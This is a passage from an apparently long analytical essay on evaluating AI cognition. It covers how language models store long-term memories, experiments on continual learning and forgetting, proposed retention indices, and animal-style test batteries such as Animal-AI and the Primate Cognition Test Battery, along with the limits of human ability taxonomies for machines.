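| | Events, 1 | Summarise earlier conversations with the user | A week |
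| Verbatim | Short sequences, 1 | Repeat a phone number or a limerick | 48 hours' worth |
| | Sets, 1 | Name at least 90% of 10–20 words, with few wrong additions | 48 hours' worth |
| | Designs, 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram | 48 hours' worth |

The tester must start a new session before asking any of these questions. Unlike a person's working memory, a language model's doesn't empty by itself within a short time. While the session stays open, the model can usually repeat a phone number as exactly after an hour as after a second. Closing the session removes the text, so anything the model still recalls must come from somewhere else.

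Time alone does not change a computer file, which is probably why most of the tests specify 48 hours' "worth of experiences". The system has to take in other material, and it may overwrite the phone number or fail to find it among thousands of other items. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how much material this requires. A person might have a few dozen conversations in 48 hours, whereas a software agent could process that much text in minutes.

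### Weights, context and files

A language model can draw on information from three places, one of which is its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units in its network affect one another. Training adjusts the weights, which store information about subjects such as the Congress of Vienna and English spelling. Developers stop adjusting them before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

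The context window holds the text of the current session, including any documents the user has added. The largest windows hold one to two million tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million, roughly the length of 25 novels.

The third place to store memories is in files outside the model. Software saves text to a database, searches it later and copies the relevant passages into the model's context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Transformer* says Claude remembers things about a user this way, and compares Claude to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

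| | Accepts new information during use | Survives the end of a session |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a released model | No | Yes |
| Context window | Yes | No |
| Files | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary released model can pass the tests only by using files, so whether GPT-5 had any long-term storage depends on whether files count as part of GPT-5.

### The argument that files and long contexts are workarounds

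Hendrycks and colleagues think long context windows do not count as long-term memory storage. They use the term "capability contortion" for using one strength to work around a missing ability, and a long context window is their main example. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into the window, and the model will seem to know the project. But this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

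An assistant that reads and writes 20,000 tokens an hour for eight hours a day would fill a two-million-token context window in 12.5 working days. The computation also grows faster than the text, because a standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. Ten days of text therefore require about 100 times as many comparisons as one day.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieval from files hides two separate weaknesses. One is that the model cannot reliably recall what is already in its weights, so it has to look up facts from its training data. The more serious one is that it has no continually updated memory of its own experience. They accept that RAG can search private documents, but they consider database lookup a poor substitute for integrated memory.

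In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of writing an essay with a model. The model's suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs. They become good after Patel rewrites one and explains what was wrong, but the model loses its grasp of his style when the session ends. Patel also complains that Claude Code, a programming agent, often reverses a hard-won improvement after summarizing its conversation, because the summary leaves out the reason for the change.

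### The argument that a notebook is a memory

Mowshowitz replies that Patel could largely fix the essay problem by starting each session with a set of good examples. If a few paragraphs are enough to teach the model Patel's style, someone can save them. On this view, a model with well-kept notes has a memory, even though the notes are stored outside the network.

Burnell and colleagues would probably agree, since they favour testing the whole system and are neutral about how it remembers. A system that looks up a phone number in a file would get the same credit as one that stores the number in its weights, if both retain it equally long and accurately.

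The brain's structure is also some evidence for this view. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly, so pairing a fast store with a slow one is not obviously a contortion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a machine's long-term memory could be an added module, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights attached to a larger model. If a separate module of weights would count, it is hard to see why a separate module of text should be ruled out on principle.

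A better reason to doubt notebooks is that a system has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter, and later has to realise that a note is relevant. Another is that some knowledge, such as a feel for which bugs are serious, is hard to put into words. But a test could reveal all of these failures, so an evaluator can allow notebooks and check whether they work.

The existing tests would reveal little of this. Most require the system to recall a fact, a story or a list of explicit steps, all of which are easily written down. None measures whether the system does a task better after a month of practice. A system with a good multimedia database could score ten out of ten for storage and still make the same mistakes at work every day. If Hendrycks and colleagues want the domain to measure continual learning, they should add tests of improvement, which would be a better safeguard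 than excluding files.

If GPT-5 correctly repeats a new phone number during a session but cannot recall it the next day, Burnell and colleagues would count this as a failure of memory, which they list separately from learning. Khoja and Hiscott would call it an inability to learn, because the model's weights never changed. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within the context window, and say that a robust system should also retain what it learns.

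However, their split could hide the problem that the AGI definition makes obvious. Their memory faculty includes knowledge of the world, where GPT-5 is strong, and many of their learning tasks could be completed in one session. An evaluator who averaged the tasks within each faculty might therefore give GPT-5 respectable scores for both learning and memory, even though it retained nothing from one day to the next.

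### Did memory features deserve points in 2025?

ChatGPT already had a memory feature when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues rule out external tools, but their example is internet search, and it is unclear whether a product's own memory counts as external. They ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT decides how much reasoning a question needs, so they were testing more than the model alone. They do not publish results for the individual tests.

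A text database could in principle pass the tests of preferences, procedures, stories, events and short sequences, which are worth five points in total. It might earn a sixth point for sets, although one of those tasks uses a slideshow. The other four points are for faces, voices, films and diagrams. Six more points would have raised GPT-5's total from 57 to 63.

The real memory features would probably have earned less. A product that saves brief notes about the user may keep a preference for the Oxford comma but lose the wording of a limerick. GPT-5 could reasonably have received one or two points, with the strongest case for remembering preferences. That would hardly change the sum, but it would greatly raise the stricter averages that penalize a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues could have avoided the ambiguity by publishing two results, one with the memory feature on and one with it off.

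### Measuring how much a system retains

Reynolds proposes replacing the single test with the durable learning index, which measures retention over time. The evaluator teaches the system a set of items, tests it immediately, and retests it after 24, 72 and 168 hours in new sessions without tools or earlier context. The share retained is each later score divided by the immediate score, capped at 1. The index is the average share over all delays and items.

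For example, suppose a system learns a cipher, some invented biographies and a story:

| Item | Right after teaching | 24 hours | 72 hours | 168 hours | Average share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Biographies | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Story | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the cipher, the shares are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80. The index for the three items is (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.60. As a rough guide to human performance, Reynolds suggests people might retain 85% after a day and 70% after a week, which would give an index between 0.75 and 0.80.

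The share retained is more informative than a zero or a full mark, but the formula needs a correction. Suppose a system answers 50% of the questions on a topic correctly before a lesson, 90% straight after it, and 50% the next day. It has forgotten everything it was taught, but its share retained is 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56. Reynolds excludes items that the system already knows almost perfectly, but partial knowledge and lucky guesses still raise the score. Subtracting the score before the lesson from both numbers gives the correct share, (0.50 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.

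The delays also suit people better than machines. A system with fixed weights that nobody uses between the tests will do as well after 168 hours as after 24. Requiring a set amount of other material between tests, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, would make the later results more meaningful.

Two companion indices measure other kinds of stability. The profile stability index compares a system's scores in all ten domains with its scores on a retest given after a delay, without the usual tools, or with reworded questions. The index equals (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. A system whose scores all halved would still get 1, so Reynolds also reports the change in the average score. The error-decay index measures whether a system corrects itself over several attempts. It multiplies the overall reduction in the error rate by a penalty factor for attempts that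 increased it. If the error rate goes from 80% to 60%, 40%, 50% and finally 20%, the reduction is 0.75, the penalty factor is 0.875, and the index is 0.66.

To tell a contortion from a legitimate aid, Reynolds also suggests weakening the aid and then removing it. In an invented example, two systems start with retrieval scores of 80%. One falls to 45% and then 20%, so most of its apparent ability came from the aid. The other falls only to 70% and then 65%, so the aid was adding to an ability the system already had. This test works well for a search engine but less well for storage, because a notebook may be the only place where the system keeps its experience. Removing the notebook would show that the system depends on it, but not that it is a contortion, since a person would also do badly without a hippocampus.

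### Writing new facts into the weights

Khoja and Hiscott suggest that a real solution might involve lasting changes to the weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first observed in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. A network stores each piece of knowledge across many weights that also store other knowledge, so adjusting them to learn something new can damage what it learned before.

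O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the damage by teaching twenty invented facts, one after another, to a small open model with four billion parameters. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. To answer, the model had to recall the fact from its weights and work out the consequence.

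They compared several ways of training. The simplest repeated the same statement in two formats. Another used 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. In distillation, a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt acted as a teacher, and training pushed the model without the prompt towards the same answers. After the twentieth fact, they tested the model on the first nineteen:

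| Training used for every fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Same statement repeated | 1% |
| Distillation, using answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation, using answers the model wrote | 27–31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

Even the best method lost more than half of the answers after only twenty facts. When the original model had the relevant fact in its prompt, it answered 91% of questions correctly, though under a more lenient standard. For simple facts, then, putting a note in the context window still worked much better than changing the weights. The comparison somewhat favors the prompt, because someone had already picked out the right note and most of the facts contradicted the model's existing knowledge. Facts that don't contradict it, such as a phone number, might be easier to store in the weights.

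Whether the model could still recall a fact depended mainly on how it learned later facts. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught one fact and then ten others. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the original by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the original fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore cannot protect a memory just by teaching it well, because careless later training can still make it unusable.

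The model also appeared to keep part of the information about forgotten facts, though it could not use it. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, it still assigned the statement of that fact a higher probability than it had before training, and typically 69% of the original increase remained. This complicates the AGI definition's separation of storage from retrieval, because a tester who asks questions and gets no right answers cannot tell which of the two has failed.

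### When notes are enough

The Berkeley-led *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares notes and weight changes more directly. It applies eight methods to one eight-billion-parameter model, which learns a series of tasks and is tested on all of them after each stage. Forgetting is measured as the accuracy on each earlier task at the end minus the accuracy just after the model learned it, so a drop from 60% to 45% gives −15 points.

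Forgetting also occurred when learning was stored in notes. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the next stage, on biology. Presumably the instructions that helped with biology had replaced those that helped with finance. A method that changed the weights while keeping the model close to its previous answers did better, finishing at or above the starting level on all three tasks.

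The best method depended on what was changing. When facts in Wikipedia changed between November 2025 and February 2026, the method that had preserved old skills well did poorly at replacing outdated information. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to whether answers are right, adapted better. In a web application, agents with either a written playbook or weight training did better than the untrained model, although their success fell as the chain of tasks grew longer.

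*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. That conclusion is fair for a small model, but larger ones may use notes much better. In Artificial Analysis' humanoid robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in most new scenes with only its own notes and code from practice. The test does not show how much the practice helped, because it included no comparison without practice.

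### Models that change while in use

Google Research has tried to build a faster memory into the model itself. Its Titans design adds a small module that updates its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, gives a network some layers that change quickly and others slowly. Its test model, HOPE, outperformed standard Transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such methods were probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

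*CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that updates a language model after release. The model learns from feedback on its work and rehearses earlier experiences to limit forgetting. The paper also cites evidence that larger models forget more, which is a reason for caution about results from small ones.

In November, a team led by Jiajun Fan went further and let a model edit itself. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model examined its failures on mathematics problems. It found an internal pattern that distinguished the answers it had finished from those that ran out of space, and it weakened that pattern in its weights. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 new problems. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may later see the work as a major turning point. The result is impressive, but the model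 repaired a general fault in how it worked, which would not help it remember yesterday's conversation.

A company might hesitate to release a model that keeps learning, even if the method worked well. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback is the loss of certification, because every benchmark result and safety review applies to one exact set of weights. It proposes updates that provably leave the released file unchanged. This may simplify the certification paperwork, but a model that has learned something will sometimes behave in new ways that the old tests did not cover. AGI scores have the same problem. A keynote talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), points out that many existing techniques assume a single, unchanging model. A cognitive profile of a learning system would need a date, and two copies could have different profiles after a month with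 different users.

A database avoids much of this trouble because a company can inspect it, delete an entry and keep each user's information separate. That is probably one reason chat products use databases.

### Did the gap need a breakthrough?

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott thought only storage needed a breakthrough. Others were more optimistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that developers only needed to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

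Douglas's prediction looks wrong so far, at least for publicly available products. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel still maintains that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result. The experiments with weights also suggest that researchers have reduced the problem but not solved it. Khoja and Hiscott therefore seem to have been right about learning from experience.

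They were probably too pessimistic about the ten points themselves. A developer who combined a large context window with good search and a database of text, sound and images could pass most of the nine tests with ordinary engineering, if the grader allowed it. A breakthrough would be needed only if the grader ruled out files or added tests of improvement with practice.

AI systems have also become far more capable since GPT-5, especially in mathematics, without an obvious solution to this problem. This counts against the strongest reading of the engine analogy, in which one defective part severely limits everything else. A system may spend hours on a proof, but it can keep the relevant work in its context or in files for that long. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Many of those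 experts learned their work by doing it for years, so the forecast presumably assumes that researchers, human or artificial, will solve continual learning before then.

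## Test batteries from animal research

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, cannot give a crow instructions as they could a person, and they cannot assume that its abilities divide up the way a person's do. They usually place food where, as far as possible, the animal can get it only by using the ability they want to test. Hernández-Orallo suggested using such exercises to test AI, and he and colleagues in Cambridge and London have since built a large collection of them.

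### Ruling out simpler explanations

Animals often get the food in a test without using the ability it is meant to measure. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain what it did. The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small, involuntary movements by the questioner, and usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

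*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual precautions in animal experiments. Experimenters remove cues that would give the answer away, such as the smell of food in a maze. They run transfer tests, which call for the same ability with different objects or movements, so that an animal cannot succeed by repeating a learned sequence of actions. They often count only an animal's first experience of a new setting.

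These precautions take a lot of work in tests of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Newborn chicks treat the first moving object they see as a companion and try to rejoin it. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, a 2024 study of chicks raised in virtual worlds, each chick spent its first four days with one virtual object that never went behind anything. In later tests, two screens rose from the floor and the object disappeared behind one of them. The chicks spent significantly more time near that screen, although they had never seen an object hidden before the tests began.

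Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a similar experiment on software agents and children in a simulated arena. The food rolled behind a wall, fell into one of three cups, or fell into one of several holes in the floor. Each control deals with a different explanation for the results:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
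|---|---|
| The agent found the food by luck | Agents that move at random attempt the same tasks |
| It navigates well but remembers nothing | A hand-written agent approaches food it can see and goes round obstacles, but has no memory |
| It goes to the place where it last saw the food | The lights go out while the food is still rolling, midway between the two sides |
| It goes behind the largest wall | The cups have walls of equal width, and the holes have no walls |
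| It failed because it steers badly | The layout is the same, but the food stays visible |

Ten of the agents had learned by reinforcement, from rewards. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the most successful of these, by the two kinds of comparison agent, and by 30 children aged 4 to 7:

| | Cups, food visible | Cups, hidden | Holes, visible | Holes, hidden | Rolling, visible | Rolling, hidden |
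|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 13 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Hand-written agent | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Best trained agent | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

The hole task gives the clearest result. The trained agent did as well as the children when it could see the food, which shows it could steer to a hole, but it nearly always failed once the food was out of sight. Its score of zero on the cup task with hidden food is much less informative, because it also failed when the food was visible. The rolling task alone would have been misleading, because the hand-written agent passed almost half of the hidden versions even though it had no memory.

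The same agent passed only 18% of the basic navigation tasks, fewer than the random agents, although it had trained on them before moving on to other tasks. An agent of the same design that trained only on the basic navigation tasks passed 80%. This looks like catastrophic forgetting, which makes continual learning difficult.

### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Comparative psychologists also combine tests into batteries. The most comprehensive one for primates is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Esther Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007 after giving it to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. *The lemur baseline*, a later study that used the same battery, groups its 16 tasks into six scales:

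| | Scale | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Space | Remembering where food is; object permanence; following food when the tester rotates or swaps its containers |
| | Quantities | Choosing the larger amount; adding amounts |
| | Causality | Finding food from a noise or a bump; using a tool; choosing a suitable tool |
| Social | Social learning | Copying a solution that a person demonstrates |
| | Communication | Understanding a person's cues; pointing; noticing whether a person is paying attention |
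| | Theory of mind | Following a person's gaze; understanding what a person is trying to do |

The children and the chimpanzees performed about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. A single average score would have put the children ahead without showing that their advantage was mainly in the social tasks.

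This evidence comes from differences between species, whereas the evidence behind CHC theory comes from differences between people. Comparing species can show that the two abilities are separate even if they are correlated within each species. The result is open to dispute, because the demonstrators and the people giving cues were human, which probably helped the children. The original tasks also lacked control conditions that *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* added.

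Other researchers have since widely used the battery, in full or in part. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports its use with ten more primate species and four parrot species. More than a third of the battery's tasks are social, a far larger share than in the AGI definition.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced Animal-AI, a virtual laboratory for physical tasks like these. The agent is a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It sees only what is in front of it and can move forwards or backwards and turn. Green and yellow spheres represent food, and touching anything red ends the attempt in failure. The agent loses points at every step, which imitates the hunger that makes a laboratory animal hurry. It passes if its final score exceeds a threshold, which the designers usually set so that it must collect as much of the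 food as possible.

For the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, 60 teams had four months to train agents. They could build any practice arena they liked from the available objects, but the organisers kept the 900 tests secret. These were 300 tasks in three slightly different versions each. Crosby and colleagues compared the entries with a simple baseline agent that moves towards food-coloured pixels and away from red ones:

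| Category | Tests | Baseline | Best score | Average of entries that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 57% | 76% | 61% |
| Y-shaped mazes | 69 | 73% | 88% | 76% |
| Detours | 45 | 0% | 31% | 18% |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7% | 52% | 31% |
| Working out where food must be | 27 | 0% | 26% | 14% |
| Waiting for a better reward | 30 | 32% | 50% | 29% |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 41% | 44% | 31% |
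| Object permanence | 90 | 0% | 26% | 8% |
| Number | 90 | 41% | 50% | 41% |
| Tool use | 126 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Changed colours and surprises | 90 | 27% | 54% | 35% |
| Lights going out | 90 | 29% | 58% | 41% |

The column of best scores combines results from different agents. On the organisers' results page for the Animal-AI Olympics, which divides the tests into finer categories, an entry called ironbar leads in object permanence and one called DeepFox leads in tool use.

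The baseline shows why Morgan's canon is useful. It scored 41% on the number tasks by adding up coloured pixels, since the side with more food often has more of them. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence that an agent has some idea of quantity. On the support and gravity tasks, the better entries averaged less than the baseline. Many did not recognise food in the top half of their view, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground.

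Crosby and colleagues also measured generality by the spread of an agent's category scores. Of two agents with the same average, they regarded the one with more even scores as more general. By their standard, only the top two entries, Trrrrr and ironbar, were relatively general. Spread has the same weakness as the stricter averages of AGI scores, because it also reflects differences in how hard the tests are. If every agent fails the tool-use tests, an agent that improves in other categories will look more specialised.

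Reinforcement learning did not quickly solve these tasks. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, trained a newer method, Dreamer-v3, on one version of each of the 300 tasks and then tested it on all 900. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th in the competition, two places ahead of a hand-written agent. The competition winner had trained for almost three times as many steps, so the comparison does not show that the newer method was worse.

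### Agents compared with children

In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks into an online game to find out whether people could do them. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 competition agents, after excluding anyone who could not manage the simplest navigation. The children averaged 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well on two levels, reaching food in the open and choosing between visible rewards. The children did significantly better on the other eight, and at least six children solved each task.

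Age made little difference to the children's performance, but experience with video games was associated with it, which suggests that the game partly measured skill with the controls. The children also had twice as long as the agents for each task, to allow for their reaction times and the quality of their screens.

Ironbar and Trrrrr both scored at the 22nd percentile of the children overall, but their profiles were very different. Ironbar was at the 97th percentile for reaching food but the 1st for tasks with irrelevant changes, such as different colours. Trrrrr was at the 46th percentile for reaching food and the 18th for tasks with irrelevant changes, and it scored below every child on object permanence. These figures resemble the profile that Burnell and colleagues propose, although each is based on only four tasks.

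The study also included transfer tests. In two versions of a Y-shaped maze, Trrrrr did well when the food was inside the Y and the agent outside, but very badly when they changed places. A child who can go round a barrier in one direction can normally go round it in the other. Trrrrr had probably learned something narrower than a general ability to make detours.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script of commands, such as "Go" to move a given distance and "Turn" to rotate by a given angle. It could also write down its reasoning. Mecattaf and colleagues did not let the models call more powerful programs, because these might do the thinking that the tasks are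 meant to test.

Each model attempted each task three times. The models passed some tasks on the two easiest levels but few on the harder ones, and the children outperformed them throughout. Adding a worked example with pictures made no consistent difference on the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on two of them, while Gemini got worse on the same two. With 12 attempts per level, one extra success raises a model's score by about eight percentage points, so these changes could be due to chance.

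These results are a poor guide to current models. In Artificial Analysis' November 2026 humanoid robot test, every model reached the goal in every walking episode.

### Inferring an ability from the pattern of failures

Most of these comparisons use the average result in a category, which can hide the reason for a failure. Suppose that three agents each attempt 40 tasks, ten of each type below, and all pass half of them:

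| Where the food is | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and visible | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Near and hidden | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Far and visible | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Far and hidden | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Agent A apparently cannot keep track of hidden food, agent B cannot travel far, and agent C is unreliable at everything. On a new task with food hidden nearby, their average scores predict a 50% chance of success for all three, but the pattern of their results predicts that A will fail and B will succeed.

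*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a statistical method. The researcher first describes the demands of each task, such as the distance to the food. For object permanence, the demand is the number of possible hiding places multiplied by the time the food has been out of sight.

The researcher then specifies how abilities and demands produce a pass or a failure. In a simplified version, the chance of meeting one demand depends on the gap between ability and demand, as in item response theory. If a task needs two abilities, the method multiplies the two chances. An agent two units above the navigation demand and two units below the object permanence demand has a chance of passing of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%. Averaging the two chances would give 50%.

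Finally, a computer estimates the agent's abilities from its test results. It starts with almost no assumptions about them, then gives more weight to the ability levels that would make the agent's actual pattern of passes and failures likely. This produces a cognitive profile with a margin of error for each ability.

This method is non-compensatory, but it avoids the main problem with taking a geometric mean of AGI domain scores because it multiplies two abilities only when a task needs both. For example, an agent that cannot track hidden objects gets no penalty on a task where nothing is hidden.

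Burden and colleagues also measure navigation ability on the same scale as the distance to the food, so they can assess one agent without testing other people or agents. In item response theory, by contrast, adding test-takers can change the estimates for the existing ones.

They applied a simple version with two abilities, navigation and eyesight, to 68 Olympics entrants on 69 tasks. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the profiles predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agents' average pass rates did. The average already predicts well for agents that pass almost everything or almost nothing.

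A harder check used 30 invented agents. One team decided what each agent could do and simulated its results on object permanence tasks. A second team, without knowing the answers, inferred each agent's abilities from those results and described about 75% of the agents correctly. The method was good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent. It failed to detect "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to where the food had last appeared. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the method can distinguish only explanations that researchers build into the model, and they had not included the type of task.

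### Compared with human taxonomies

An animal battery requires fewer assumptions about the structure of a mind than CHC theory does. A researcher can test detour solving and object permanence without deciding whether they belong to one broad ability or two. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) presents this as an advantage, because abilities that are correlated in animals may not be correlated in AI.

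The tests also cover abilities that factor analysis misses because nearly all adults share them, such as knowing that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a wall. The Olympics agents lacked this ability. A self-driving car, for example, needs it to allow for a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

But Animal-AI has no tests of reading, general knowledge, speech or formal mathematics, and most of its tasks are short, so it does not test whether an agent remembers anything a week later. It overlaps with the AGI definition mainly in visual processing, working memory, planning and adaptation. An evaluator could use it to supplement those parts of the definition but not to replace the whole.

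The Olympics categories also come from biology. Finding food, waiting for a better meal and using tools are problems that animals evolved to solve, and only two of the 12 categories were designed specifically for AI. Morgan's canon has a similar limitation because it relies on ranking mental abilities from lower to higher, and arithmetic, which ranks high for a horse, is trivial for a computer. When a language model solves a puzzle, the simpler explanation might be that it has read about it. This is a real possibility here because the organisers published all 900 tests after the competition.

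Another difference, according to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), is that AI systems can use human language to explain themselves and describe their own limits. An evaluator can therefore question a model, which is not possible with an animal. The model's answers are not enough on their own, since it may explain object permanence well and then look for hidden food in the wrong place.

### Poor performance or a missing ability?

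The interface may have caused the language models' failures, and Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge several problems with it. A model saw only one picture after each script, so if it turned halfway round, it could miss food it had passed on the way. Many attempts narrowly missed the food because the model could not correct its course while moving. It could use at most 30 scripts per task, and it started each task with no experience of the earlier ones, whereas the children could learn from one task to the next.

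The usual reply is to distinguish competence, the ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction influential in the 1960s. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of tool-use tests in which some adults avoid a trap on top of a tube even though they know that things do not fall upwards. A failure is direct evidence only about performance, so to conclude that the competence is missing, a tester has to show that nothing else in the task explains the failure.

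Matched control tasks can help show whether an agent failed because of its reasoning or its steering. When the trained agent's success with the holes fell from 70% to 6%, its body and steering controls had not changed, so clumsy steering could not explain the drop. The language models' 40 tasks lacked this comparison because they were selected at random from the competition, without a visible version of each hidden task. The models had successes on the easiest levels, so the interface did not make every task impossible, but harder levels often need more precise movement as well as more reasoning.

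People can also misuse the distinction by blaming the interface for any failure. Anyone who claims that a model has a hidden ability should therefore specify which change would reveal it. The claim about GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 met this standard, since the model's score nearly tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning between moves. The same caution applies to success, because the "fraudster" agents performed well without the competence being tested.

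Mecattaf and colleagues suggest letting models control the agent frame by frame, or first training them on simple navigation. Such training would change the system under test, but this would matter little if the training covered only steering. Current models may not need it. Testing a current model on the same tasks with the object hidden and with it visible would measure object permanence much better than the 2024 experiment did.

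## Whether a human taxonomy can describe machine cognition

A matched control can show that an agent keeps track of hidden food, but not that the agent has a distinct ability, object permanence, that it would also use on other tasks. The same limit applies when an evaluator reports a language model's "reasoning" or "working memory", because those names come from research on people.

A list of human abilities can serve as a standard or as a description. As a standard, it specifies what a system must do to match people. Similarly, a driving test covers parking and junctions, and an examiner could give it to a self-driving car without assuming that the car's software has a separate part for each. As a description, the list is a claim about how the system is organised, for example that reasoning is a single ability, separate from working memory, and that a weakness in it explains failures on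 many tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly use CHC theory as a standard, since they define AGI by comparison with an educated adult. But they also compare a mind to an engine limited by its defective parts, which treats the ten domains as a description of the machine's working parts. The two uses are hard to separate because no test covers everything. An examiner who watches someone park twice assumes that the person could also park on a different street, which is an assumption about how the skill is organised. An objection to the description can therefore also weaken the standard if it undermines the inference from tested tasks to untested ones.

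### Factors explain differences between people

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that a factor explains why people's scores differ and need not exist inside any one of them. They imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account involves perception, memory and insight but not general intelligence, which becomes relevant only in explaining why Einstein solves more of these problems than other people do.

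They argue in part that a cause has to vary along with its effect, but in an ordinary set of test results each person has one fixed position on the factor. The data can therefore support the claim that a person less intelligent than Einstein would have scored lower, but not the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. Nobody has shown that a change in intelligence within one person works like a difference between two people, as a change in height does. Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could.

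A pattern between people can even reverse within each person. Suppose that three typists each work on a careful day and a hurried day (the numbers are invented):

| Typist | Careful: words per minute | Careful: errors | Hurried: words per minute | Hurried: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 6 | 40 | 9 |
| Ben | 50 | 4 | 60 | 7 |
| Carla | 70 | 2 | 80 | 5 |

On either day, the faster typists make fewer errors, but each typist makes three more errors when hurrying. Someone who knew only the comparison between typists might advise Ana to type faster to reduce her errors. There is a similar reversal with speed in AI, since a single model often does better when it takes longer.

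Borsboom and colleagues also cite simulations in which some individuals' results followed one factor and others' followed two or more. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the whole population very well, even when most individuals had a different structure. A good fit to data from thousands of people therefore does not show that CHC theory describes any one of them.

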